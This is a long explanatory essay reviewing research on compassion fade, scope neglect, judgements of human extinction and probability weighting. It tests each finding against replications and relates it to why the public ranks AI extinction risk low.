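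In another experiment, the researchers told some participants, before asking for money, that people tend to react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Those participants gave less to Rokia and no more to the statistical victims, so learning about the bias made giving more consistent only by reducing it. Participants who did arithmetic beforehand also gave less to Rokia than those who described their feelings, but the choice of task made no difference to gifts for the statistical victims.

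Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) concluded in *Compassion Fade* that concern can start to decline with the second child. Swedish students said they would give an average of 37.7 kronor to either Rokia or a boy called Moussa alone, but only 26.3 kronor to the two together. With real money, the gap narrowed to 24.5 kronor for one child against 21.5 for both, a difference that was statistically significant only on a lenient, one-sided test.

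They then attached sensors to the faces of 107 students to record activity in the muscle that draws the cheek into a smile. The muscle was more active when the students looked at one child than when they looked at two or eight. Average gifts fell from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. This decline is much smaller than the collapse in Slovic's drawing, but the amount per child fell steeply, from 24.9 kronor for one child to less than 3 kronor each for eight.

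Donations did not fall for a larger group when the children were presented as a family. Västfjäll and colleagues showed some students eight unrelated children in separate photographs, and showed others the same eight in one photograph as a family. The unrelated children attracted an average of 20.0 kronor and the family 32.1, about the same as a single child. These averages are rough because the experiment had only 131 participants spread over five versions.

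In their last experiment, which dealt with deaths instead of gifts, 559 students had to choose a plan for a derailed train that was leaking poison. One plan carried an even chance of 60 deaths or 40. Another carried an even chance of 150 deaths or none, and roughly half of the students chose it. In a second version, the better outcome of the riskier plan was one death instead of none, and the page showed the victim's name and photograph. He was an engineer called John Davis. This raised the expected deaths only from 75 to 75.5, but the share who chose the plan fell to 34%. Västfjäll and colleagues attribute the drop to the power of a single identified victim. But the change also removed the chance that nobody would die, which had attracted many students to the plan. The experiment didn't include a version with one unnamed death, which would have separated the two explanations.

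### Unable to feel, or unwilling

Slovic and his colleagues attribute the decline to a limited capacity to feel. People see an individual as a single coherent thing, and can picture and focus on that person. A group is harder to picture. Attention spreads across its members, and people don't form an image strong enough to produce much feeling.

In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed that people would feel strongly about groups of victims if they let themselves. People foresee that caring about eight children will cost more money and hurt more than caring about one, so they suppress the feeling before it takes hold. This is close to Lifton's idea that people shut out what they can't bear. If the proposal is right, sympathy shouldn't fall as the number of victims grows when people don't expect a costly request.

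Cameron and Payne showed 120 people either one child or eight from Darfur, and told half that they would later be asked how much they would donate. Those who expected the request felt more compassion for one child than for eight, while the others felt more for the eight. In related work, Cameron and Payne found lower sympathy for eight children only among people who were relatively good at controlling their emotions, as one would expect if feeling less for larger groups takes skill.

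Measurements of facial muscles are evidence against avoidance as the cause. If it were, distress should predict how much people give. Västfjäll and colleagues found that activity in the smile muscle predicted donations, but activity in the frown muscles did not. They argue that people give less to larger groups because helping them feels less good.

Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the Darfur experiment with 1,177 people, almost ten times the original number. Participants felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the researchers had told them about a donation, but they gave about as much to eight as to one. The five researchers, who include Slovic and Västfjäll, present the result as a problem for Cameron and Payne's account. It is at least as much of a problem for Slovic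 and Västfjäll's own account, which also predicts less compassion for eight children than for one, because people have a limited capacity to feel.

The result doesn't rule out avoidance, because the instructions often failed to set participants' expectations. More than half of those who were told nothing about a donation expected a request, probably because the page looked like a charity advertisement. A third of those who were told about one didn't expect it. Hagman and colleagues therefore also grouped participants by what they said they had expected. Even those who expected a request felt more compassion for the eight.

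The avoidance explanation also requires groups to be more painful to think about than individuals, and the evidence for that is mixed. Participants' mood fell further after they saw eight children than after they saw one. *To empathize with a group or an individual?* reports no difference in distress between participants who saw a group and those who saw an individual, but it used neutral faces with no story of need, which upset hardly anyone.

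A third possibility is that people doubt they can do much for a large group. *Helping one or helping many?* (2019), a meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, pooled 41 studies with 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. Larger groups of victims received less help. People who considered larger groups also expected helping to feel less good and achieve less. These two expectations accounted for much more of the decline than empathic concern, which the number of victims did not significantly affect.

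If that is right, "compassion collapse" is a poor name, because compassion isn't what collapses. Numbing would also be much more like helplessness. A person who gives less to eight children because the gift seems too small to make a difference may feel for them as strongly as anyone. But Västfjäll and colleagues found that students' doubts about making a difference did not explain why they gave less to two children than to one, so the question is still open.

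### What larger samples found

Most of the classic experiments were small, with about 30 people in each group, and small experiments produce many false positives. The identifiable victim effect has held up worst in replications. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, a page in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication of the Rokia research, by Maier and colleagues (2024), and marks it as failed. They estimated the effect at zero, with the upper end of their range at 0.3% of the variation in donations.

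The experiment on sick children also failed to replicate. In 2019 researchers repeated it with 2,003 Americans, of whom 1,835 remained after exclusions. They reused the original photographs, slightly blurred, and asked participants how much of an imaginary $5 they would give. Participants gave about the same to one child as to eight, and a name and photograph made no difference. Their distress and sympathy didn't vary with the number of children either. They did give less when the children were Russian.

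This test could have been more sensitive. Gifts averaged around $3, and many people offered the full $5, so they couldn't show that they would have given more to a single child. The money was also imaginary, whereas some participants in the original research gave real money. But these faults don't explain why distress and sympathy, which participants rated on a separate scale, also stayed flat.

Earlier research had already suggested that the identifiable victim effect was weak. Lee and Feeley (2016), in *The Identifiable Victim Effect*, combined 41 results from 22 experiments and found an average correlation of r = .05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means that identification explained a quarter of one percent of the variation in helping. The largest experiment, with 12,802 participants, had r = .004. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same collection, they found moderate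 evidence that researchers had published their successes more readily than their failures. After correcting for this, they estimated the correlation at .002.

Identifying a victim may change how people feel without leading them to give more. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports a series of experiments in which a photograph or a personal story altered people's emotions but never made them willing to give more. In one, a letter from parents to their child who had died of cancer reduced the amount people were willing to give to a hospital. These results count against the simple chain in Slovic's theory, in which an image produces a feeling and the feeling leads people to help.

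The final experiment in the same series did find lower donations for larger groups, so the effect of numbers has held up better than the effect of faces. But it is still inconsistent: Hagman and colleagues acknowledge that published results range from a moderate fall in help for larger groups to a small rise, with some showing no difference. *Helping one or helping many?* finds a fall on average, but a meta-analysis can only combine the results that researchers report, and those in Lee and Feeley's collection leaned towards finding the expected effect.

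| Claim | Result when others retested it |
|---|---|
| People value saving a fixed number of lives less when more are at risk | Held up twice when the page gave percentages, reversed three times when it gave only camp sizes |
| People give less as the number of victims rises | Mixed: a fall on average across published studies, no fall in two large repeats |
| People feel less compassion as the number of victims rises | Failed in both large repeats, and reversed in one |
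| People give more to an identified victim | Close to zero |
| People give in proportion to the number of victims | Nobody found this |

The finding in the last row has held up best. Even in the experiments that failed to find a collapse, people gave about as much for one child as for eight, although a donor who valued every child equally would normally give more for eight. Studies of what people would pay to prevent environmental damage support the same finding. People feel about as strongly about many victims as about a few, which is a less dramatic claim than Slovic's but much better supported.

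### From sick children to everyone alive

The slow growth of concern with the number of deaths can't alone explain why people rank AI catastrophe below the price of food. On the power curve with b = 0.3, the death of all 8 billion people still feels 935 times as bad as one death. Someone whose concern followed that curve and who thought extinction was certain would presumably rank it first.

The curve matters more when the probability is low. If a person multiplies the felt loss by the chance that it happens, a 1% chance of extinction scores about 9.4, the same as roughly 1,700 certain deaths, although the expected number of deaths is 80 million. At LeCun's ceiling of 0.01%, the score is 0.09, which is less than the score for one certain death. So a person whose feelings follow this curve and who thinks the risk is very low could rank extinction below a fatal road accident without suppressing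 any dread. A person with the same curve who put the risk at 20% could not rank it that low, so the curve explains indifference much better among sceptics than among people who think extinction is likely.

The weight people give to percentages could increase or reduce their support for measures against extinction. Extinction would kill 100% of humanity, so a measure that promised to prevent it outright might attract strong support. But real policies reduce the risk rather than eliminate it. A law that cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9% might seem as unimpressive as the plane that raised a camp's water supply from 5% to 7% of its needs.

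AI extinction also has no victims yet. Rokia was already hungry when donors read about her, but nobody can say who would die in an AI catastrophe or when. *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) found that people gave more to house a family when the charity had already picked the family from a list than when it had yet to pick one from the same list, though they learned nothing about the family in either case. This suggests that people care less when it is not yet settled who the victims will be. But the identifiable victim effect has done badly on retesting, so it would be unwise to rely much on this one result.

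Västfjäll and colleagues concede that some disasters with thousands of victims attract enormous donations, as Hurricane Katrina did when it brought in more than $4 billion. They point out that such disasters are sudden and that news coverage of them is full of footage and personal stories. There is no footage and there are no personal stories from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, though a smaller AI disaster could supply them.

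The biggest difference between AI risk and the experiments with children, refugees and storks is probably who is in danger. The experiments all asked safe people to help others, usually with a few dollars. Human extinction would kill the people being asked, along with their families. Self-interest could therefore make people care much more about AI risk than the experiments suggest, provided they believe the danger is real and near enough to affect them.

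## Why the size of a harm drops out of judgement, even when everyone could die

Migrating birds sometimes drown in uncovered oil ponds, which they mistake for water. In 1992 William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups of people what they would pay for nets to cover the ponds. One group read that 2,000 birds died this way each year, another read 20,000 and the third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

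This is scope neglect, which means valuing a problem nearly the same whatever its size. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade collected more examples in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?* (1999), and in most of them people would pay only a little more for a much larger benefit.

| What people valued | Times larger | Times more they would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Saving birds from oil ponds | 100 | 1.1 |
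| Protecting wilderness areas in four western states | 57 | 1.28 |
| Saving human lives | 10 | 1 (no effect) |
| Preventing non-fatal road injuries | 3 | 1.29 |
| Removing a risk from chlorinated drinking water | About 600 | 4 |

For someone who valued every bird or injury equally and had unlimited money, the two columns would match. Psychic numbing in Lifton's sense is unlikely to explain the wilderness result, since thinking about a national forest doesn't cause unbearable feelings that people need to shut out. Whatever makes these answers insensitive to size seems to affect judgements about dull subjects as well as terrible ones.

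### How a feeling becomes a price

Kahneman and his co-authors call their explanation judgement by prototype. The question about the ponds brings to mind a typical case, perhaps one exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in black oil. That image evokes a feeling, and the person picks a dollar amount that seems to match the strength of the feeling. The number of birds plays no part in this, because people picture much the same bird whether they have read 2,000 or 200,000.

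People seem to make this last step, from a feeling such as pity to a dollar amount, quite consistently, even though there is no exchange rate between the two. In research that Kahneman and colleagues review, people judged 28 legal cases by how outrageous the defendant's behaviour was, how severely to punish it, or how much to award in damages. Whichever question they answered, they put the cases in a similar order, with rank correlations of 0.8 or higher. On this view, people who name a dollar figure are mostly reporting how strongly they feel.

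People did want more punishment and higher damages when the harm was more severe, though they were no more outraged. Most people think murder deserves a heavier sentence than attempted murder, so they consider consequences when they decide on a punishment. They don't seem to do the same when asked about birds.

People also neglect quantity when they remember pain. In several experiments, volunteers watched unpleasant films or held a hand in cold water, reported their discomfort as they went along, and later judged the whole episode. Its length made little difference to their judgement. Adding a stretch of milder pain at the end even made people remember an episode as less unpleasant, although it contained more pain in total. They apparently judged an episode by a typical moment, and the ending strongly influenced which moment that was.

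If people judge AI disasters this way, their concern will depend heavily on what they picture. Someone who pictures a robot from a film may feel much the same about a disaster with a thousand victims as about one with a billion, while someone who pictures nothing may feel little about either.

### Numbers that are hard to judge alone

People may also ignore a quantity because they can't tell whether it is large. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among students who saw only one, offers tended to be higher for the smaller dictionary. Hardly anyone knows how many entries a music dictionary should have, so students who saw only one could judge the condition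 of its cover more easily than its number of entries.

In his next experiment, Hsee measured how easy each quality was to judge. Another 112 students set salaries for one or both of two candidates for a programming job. One candidate had excellent grades and had written 10 programs in a computer language called KY, and the other had mediocre grades and had written 70. Students rated how clear an idea they had of what these figures meant on a four-point scale, averaging 3.7 for the grades and 2.1 for the programs. As Hsee had predicted, the candidate with better grades got higher offers from students who saw only one candidate, while the more experienced candidate got somewhat higher offers from students who saw both.

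The same difficulty could explain the bird results. Both 20,000 and 200,000 sound like a lot of dead birds to someone who has seen only one of the figures. A forecast that an AI accident could kill 50,000 people might be hard to judge for the same reason, since few people know how that compares with other disasters. A forecast of extinction shouldn't have this problem, because "everyone" is the upper limit and people don't need a second number to see that it is high.

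Christopher Hsee and Yuval Rottenstreich later proposed that sensitivity to size depends on how people arrive at a value. According to *Music, pandas, and muggers* (2004), people who go by feeling notice whether there is any harm at all but hardly notice how much, while people who calculate respond more steadily to the amount. In their purest forms, the two methods would give these values for N victims:

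by feeling: v(N) = A, for any N above zero

by calculation: v(N) = k × N

Here A is the strength of feeling and k is the value of one victim. The graph for feeling steps up once from zero and then stays flat. *Frozen by stress* describes one of the experiments, in which people offered similar sums to save one panda or four when the researchers presented the animals in a way that stirred emotion.

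The evidence for this account is thinner than its fame suggests. FORRT's page *Music, Pandas, and Muggers* lists only one replication, from 2021, and marks its result as mixed. The replication repeated an experiment in which the value of a gift mattered less when the gift was music books than when it was cash. The effect appeared again but accounted for about 1% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 2% in the original.

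People can also combine feeling with calculation. Kahneman and Ritov told people about population declines in various animals, some much better loved than others, and asked how much of a $40 contribution they would spend on each. People did respond to the size of the decline, but they added it to their liking for the species when they should have multiplied. Suppose a small decline scores 6 for dolphins and 2 for an unloved fish. If the decline were five times as large, adding two points for size would raise the scores to 8 and 4, while multiplying would raise them to 30 and 10.

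People who judged a risk by adding points for the size of the harm would make a serious mistake when the harm was enormous. Someone who found AI danger faintly unreal would start with a low score, and learning that everyone might die would raise it by only a few points.

*Frozen by stress* describes research by Huang, Huang and Jiang in which people became less sensitive to scope after being reminded of death. A question about human extinction also reminds people of death, so it might discourage the careful attention to scale that answering it requires, though none of that research concerned extinction.

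### Paying more, and paying enough more

The surveys about birds and wilderness use contingent valuation, a method in which economists ask people what they would pay for something that has no market price. The results can help set the compensation a company owes after an oil spill, so much depends on whether the method works. Some of its critics had an interest in the outcome. Richard Carson, an economist who defends the method, points out in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that Desvousges, Kahneman and several others testified on behalf of oil and chemical companies before a government panel on the subject.

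Defenders of the method reply that many surveys do find people willing to pay more for a larger benefit. They also argue that income limits what people can offer. A person with $100 to spare can offer $80 to save 2,000 birds but can't offer $8,000 to save 200,000, however much they care. That is a good reason not to expect proportional answers, but it doesn't explain why people offered only $88 to save 200,000 birds. In the drinking-water survey, people would pay $3.78 to remove the smallest risk and $15.23 to remove one about 600 times as large. A proportional answer would have been about $2,300, which many households couldn't afford, but most could have paid well over $15.

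People might also care less about each additional lake once some are clean. Kahneman and colleagues doubt this, partly because reminding people of the alternatives hardly changes their answers. They add that if cleaning a few of Ontario's lakes satisfied the public's whole demand for clean lakes, polluters would benefit greatly.

People may be answering a different question from the one they were asked. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter on biases in judging global risks, describes two versions of this idea. In one, people pay for the warm glow of having done something good, and $80 buys enough of it. In the other, they have a rough sum in mind for "the environment" and offer it for any environmental cause. If either is right, a person who offers $80 for any number of birds may still know that 200,000 deaths are worse than 2,000. Their answer would express support for a cause and reveal little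 about how bad they think the deaths are.

The dispute also turns on what counts as passing. A scope test asks only whether people would pay more for the larger benefit, by a margin too large to put down to chance. Given enough participants, even $80 against $88 would pass. To find out whether people are sensitive enough, Peter Diamond and colleagues proposed an adding-up test:

price of A and B together = price of A + price of B for someone who already has A

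Imagine that people would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds and $88 to save 200,000. Researchers tell a new group that the first 2,000 are already safe and ask what they would pay to save the other 198,000. A consistent answer would be about $8, with a small allowance for the $80 already spent. But if people are responding to the image of an oily bird rather than the number of birds, they will probably say around $80 again. The two parts would then add up to $160, compared with $88 for all 200,000 birds, and the survey would fail the consistency test.

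The adding-up test checks only whether people's answers are consistent. It doesn't require them to value every bird equally, so someone who cared about saving a viable flock and little about the rest could honestly answer $8 and pass.

*Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Desvousges, Mathews and Train, 2012) found only three surveys that made it possible to judge whether answers rose enough with the quantity. In *On the adequacy of scope test results* (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, 2016), the economists who ran one of those surveys argued that the criticism of it was invalid because the critics had misread their work. An OECD review of the wider debate quotes the economist Jerry Hausman, who called contingent valuation "hopeless" in 2012, but describes his survey of the evidence as selective. It is well established that answers rise much less than the quantity does,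 but researchers still disagree about how much of that is a mistake.

### Killing 80% of humanity, or all of it

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested how people judge the death of everyone alive, using a version of Parfit's three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They lowered Parfit's 99% to 80% to make humanity's recovery more plausible, and they left out nuclear war so that participants would not be judging one particular cause.

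Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, 80% of people dying, and 100% dying. Those who ranked them in that order then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Choosing the latter means finding extinction uniquely bad, as Parfit did. Of the 213 British participants who answered the plain question, 23% chose it, compared with 19% of Americans and 37% of University of Oxford students. Parfit had predicted that most people would disagree with him, and most participants in each group did.

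Schubert and colleagues also tried four other versions of the question. One replaced humans with zebras, and another had people become sterile instead of dying. A third told participants to remember the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people and have a long future, but could not recover from extinction. The last described that future as very long and better than today in every conceivable way, with no wars, crime or depression.

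| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

These are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad. The two large samples had 1,251 British and 855 American participants, divided among the five versions. In those two samples, every increase over the plain question was statistically significant except the one for sterility among Americans.

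Schubert and colleagues conclude that people overlook the future because they feel strongly for the immediate victims and focus on their deaths. That focus is weaker when the victims are zebras or when people are sterilized rather than killed, and the reminder about the long-term consequences directs attention to what comes later. This explanation fits the results, but it makes them different from the finding that people would pay about the same however many birds were saved. With today's population, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people would kill 6.4 billion, and one that killed everyone would kill another 1.6 billion. Someone who cared equally about every death, and about nothing else, would judge the difference between no catastrophe and 80% to be four times as large as the difference between 80% and 100%. Most participants also judged the first difference to be larger, which is consistent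 with counting deaths carefully.

Most participants left out the people who might live later. That is a large omission by Parfit's standard, but on Narveson's view, those people lose nothing by never existing. In a separate American survey by the same researchers, participants were close to neutral on whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, averaging 4.45 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. They also expected the future to be only slightly better than the present, and those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse.

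The version with a wonderful future therefore does more than draw participants' attention to the future. It also tells them the future will be far happier than most of them expect, and the 77% who found extinction uniquely bad were responding to that description. The reminder is the fairer test because it doesn't promise a good future. It doubled the share in both countries, but it also put the words "the long-term consequences" in bold, which some participants may have taken as a hint about the right answer. Schubert (2019), in a blog post about the research, concluded that people's views on extinction may be unstable, partly because most have not thought much about it.

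The people who found extinction uniquely bad without prompting had already made reducing extinction risk their most important cause. The researchers recruited them through social media groups devoted to reducing such risks and through the effective altruism newsletter, which serves a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. The researchers suggest that this judgement may motivate such people. But people could equally learn it after joining a community where Parfit's argument is well known. The final sample was also small, with 71 people.

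### High on its own, low on a list

Even without Parfit's argument, most people think preventing extinction matters. In the separate American survey, 78% called extinction bad, and on average participants leaned towards funding work to prevent it over areas such as education and health care. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority.

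When Coleman's team asked 251 other Americans to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth by average rank, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. But its ranks varied more than they would have if people had placed it at random, so many people must have put it near the very top or the very bottom.

Coleman and colleagues also asked how likely extinction would have to be this century to be the top priority. The median answer was 30% among Americans in their first survey and 40% in a Chinese sample. With 8 billion people alive, a 30% chance of extinction means 2.4 billion expected deaths. People probably picked a percentage that sounds serious for any danger, such as a flood or a bankruptcy, rather than working out the expected deaths and deciding that 2 billion was too few to outrank health care.

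An experiment with 1,000 Americans supports that reading. Half of them first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of a million people, and said how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. When they answered the same question about the whole world, their median answer was 9.5%, compared with 20% for those who had not thought about the city. They apparently judged extinction by comparing it with the smaller disaster, as Hsee's account would predict.

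But the city question made no difference to what participants wanted done. They also chose between reducing extinction risk and each of five current concerns, on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favoured reducing extinction risk. The averages were 0.64 with the city question and 0.54 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Another experiment gave some participants 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying a probability by the size of the harm. The training didn't change their priorities either, with scores of −0.69 for those who received it and −0.68 for those who didn't.

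These results are evidence against the idea that people would rank extinction higher if they grasped its size. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed and may not come from calculating how large a harm is. Many participants may also feel a stronger duty to people who are suffering now, or doubt that the money would do much good.

AI appeared in these experiments only as one possible cause, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. To test scope neglect about AI directly, researchers could tell one group that an AI disaster might kill a thousand people, another that it might kill a million, and a third that it might kill everyone, then compare how concerned the groups are. They would have to give every group the same probability, since people may reasonably think larger disasters are less likely.

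### The end of the world as a story

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent advocate of the view that AI could cause human extinction, suspected that people not only fail to register how many deaths extinction would involve, but also think about it differently from smaller harms. He observed that people who would never hurt a child respond to talk of extinction by wondering whether the human species deserves to survive. Extinction would include the destruction of Paris and the death of every child, yet the same people would be appalled by a proposal to destroy Paris alone, or by the news that their own child had cancer.

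Yudkowsky's explanation is that people evaluate descriptions of events instead of the events themselves. They associate "the end of the world" with myths, prophecies and films, so they think about it as they would think about a story. Deaths stop seeming bad, and whether the story ends happily becomes a matter of taste. He thought this happened with disasters much larger than any in recorded history, perhaps from around 500 million deaths upwards. Thinking about AI risk might be especially prone to this, because journalists so often bring up the *Terminator* films as though the events in them had really happened.

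He admitted that this was "only an anecdotal observation" and that nobody had yet run experiments on the psychology of extinction. Some later findings fit his suspicion. Coleman's team asked in three surveys whether extinction within a century would be good or bad. Between 21% and 27% of participants said neither, and another 7% to 9% said it would be good. So many people would probably not be neutral about the deaths of their own families.

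In research by Schubert's team, 90% of British participants ranked the death of all zebras as the worst outcome and no catastrophe as the best, but only 83% gave the corresponding ranking for humans. The American figures were 92% and 88%. Some people seem readier to treat extinction as a tragedy when it happens to another species. But they may believe that the planet would be better off without us, an opinion about nature that needn't come from films.

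Other findings count against Yudkowsky, because they suggest that the people studied didn't respond to extinction as they would to a film. Most of Coleman's participants imagined extinction as a catastrophe with a great deal of suffering, and one of their main reasons for calling it bad was the pain of the people who would die. Schubert's participants seem to have thought so much about the victims that they forgot about the future.

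The wording may explain part of the conflict. Schubert's plain question didn't use the word "extinction". It described a catastrophe that "immediately kills 100% of the world's population", which makes it hard to forget that people die, whereas Yudkowsky was talking about the effect of grander phrases. Researchers could test his idea by asking one group how bad human extinction would be, and another how bad it would be if everyone now alive, including their own families, were killed. If he is right, the second group should be much less likely to answer "neither good nor bad".

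## How people handle small probabilities and fast growth

The stakes of AI danger depend on how likely it is and how many people it would kill. People seem to react strongly to some unlikely dangers and very little to others. During Donald Trump's first presidency, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman noted in *Priorities for Preventive Action* that the US government was spending over $100 billion a year on fighting terrorism, which killed about as many Americans as lightning and accidents with home appliances. Yet hundreds of thousands of Italians live close to Vesuvius, an active volcano, and seem calm about it.

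Neither response is necessarily a mistake. The spending may be keeping deaths from terrorism low, and a family that left Vesuvius would lose its home and perhaps its income. But psychologists have also found both overreaction and neglect in simple gambles, where these explanations don't apply. Whether people overreact to a risk or neglect it seems to depend a good deal on how they learned about it.

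### A 1% chance that counts as 4%

People who read that a loss has a small probability usually give that probability too much weight. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed that people multiply the badness of an outcome by a decision weight, w(p), instead of by its probability, p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. For losses, the median estimate of γ was 0.69, which gives these weights:

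| Probability | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 5% | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 0.45 |
| 90% | 0.77 |

A 10% chance is ten times as large as a 1% chance, but people give it only about four times as much weight when making decisions. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this happens because people judge a probability by its distance from impossibility and certainty. A rise from 0 to 10% makes an impossible event possible, so it influences a decision more than a rise from 30% to 40%.

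The estimate comes from 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and guaranteed amounts of money. The median student thought a 1% chance of losing $400 was about as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the gamble would cost only $4 on average. People with this attitude will buy insurance even when it costs more than they would lose on average without it.

Probability weighting should make people more worried about AI. On the power curve with b = 0.3, where each extra death adds less feeling than the last, a 1% chance of human extinction feels as bad as about 1,700 certain deaths. Replacing the 1% with its weight of 0.04 raises that to about 170,000. But the theory also predicts that concern will respond weakly to evidence. If new research raised someone's estimate from 1% to 10%, expected deaths would grow tenfold but their concern would grow only about fourfold.

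The students chose between gambles over a few hundred dollars, so their choices may not show how people weigh a risk of everyone dying. The formula also fits those choices well only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so even the weight for a 1% chance is uncertain. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledged that "very small probabilities can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether".

In insurance experiments that Gary McClelland and colleagues reported in 1993, many people treated a small risk as zero and offered nothing to insure against it. Others offered far more than the average loss, so an average would describe neither group. A similar split may explain why Americans' rankings of extinction varied so much in the survey by Coleman and colleagues. But people with different values would also rank extinction differently, even if they all thought it equally likely.

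### Learning a risk from experience

People who live near Vesuvius can form an opinion of the volcano without looking up a probability, because they see it every day without an eruption. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested whether people treat rare events differently when they learn about them from experience rather than from stated probabilities, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*.

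In one experiment, 100 Israeli students chose between two options, such as losing 3 points for certain or taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Half of the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could click each as often as they liked to see its outcomes, before making one choice that counted. In this example, 36% of those who read the odds took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by clicking. Across six such problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if experience makes people give rare events too little weight.

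Students who learned by clicking mostly stopped early, with a median of 15 clicks across the two buttons. Someone who clicks seven times on a button with a 10% chance of a large loss has a 48% chance of never seeing that loss. Overall, 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. Some of them didn't know the event existed, so they can hardly have underweighted it.

The gap is usually much smaller than the original experiment suggested. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people and found an average gap of 9.7 points. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe, and on one measure it nearly disappeared when both were risky. The largest cause was that people saw only small samples of outcomes, but some of the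 gap remained even when what they saw matched the true odds almost exactly.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the same gap could lead parents and doctors to disagree about vaccination. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccination, while the doctor has vaccinated hundreds of children and seen no seizures. People who follow AI news may be in both positions at once, since they read warnings of extinction and then use a chatbot all week without incident. In the laboratory, experience tends to outweigh stated odds. When people choose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1-in-20 chance of losing 20, they start by preferring the certain loss but switch to the gamble after seeing the results of fewer than five rounds.

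This experience is a poor guide to the risk from AI. Someone who has used a chatbot every day for three years has seen over 1,000 days pass without disaster. That is evidence about the systems they used, but very little evidence about more capable ones that don't exist yet. Nor can anyone learn about extinction from experience, because nobody would survive it. People who rely on experience will therefore treat the risk as zero, however large it is.

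### When feeling drowns out the odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2002 that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is, a tendency he called probability neglect. Fear of terrorism is an example, because most people can picture an attack but few could say how likely one is to kill them.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, found experimental support for a similar idea. People preferred cash to a more emotional prize, a kiss from a film star, when they were certain to get their choice, but preferred the kiss when the chance of winning was low. Rottenstreich and Hsee concluded that the weighting curve bends more sharply for outcomes that stir emotion, so going from no chance to a small chance matters even more and further increases matter even less. This resembles their later account of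 how people who go by feeling respond to the number of victims.

FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* lists one replication of that experiment, from a large international project that Klein and colleagues reported in 2018, and marks it as failed. The difference was tiny (d = −0.08, where 0.2 is conventionally small) and in the opposite direction to the one predicted. However, the replication tested a pleasant prize, so its result may not apply to something frightening like AI catastrophe. In a 1975 experiment by Elliott, people waiting for an electric shock had much the same heart rate whether the chance of a shock was 50% or 100%. This is only weak support for Sunstein, because it concerns heart rate rather than decisions, and a 50% chance is not small.

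The four accounts make different predictions about a harm that has never happened:

| Account | How people respond to the harm | If they learn the risk is 1%, not 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting of stated probabilities | More strongly than its probability warrants | Concern falls by about three quarters |
| Learning from experience | Hardly at all | No change, because they already treat it as zero |
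| Rounding small risks down | Not at all in some people, too strongly in others | Concern disappears in people who round 1% to zero |
| Probability neglect | Strongly if the harm is vivid, weakly if it isn't | Little change |

So it isn't contradictory for people to overreact to one remote danger and ignore another, or for the same person to do both with AI. Someone might be frightened by a headline that gives a 5% chance of extinction, then worry less as ordinary weeks go by, without changing their mind about the 5%. A poll taken on the day of the headline would show more concern than one taken a month later.

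### Two per cent, or one in 30 million

All of these accounts assume that people have a probability in mind to weight, round down or ignore. Most people may not have one for AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 American college graduates for the percentage probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 2%, compared with 5% for extinction from any cause.

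The institute then asked the same people again in a different format. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants filled in the missing number in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was now 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

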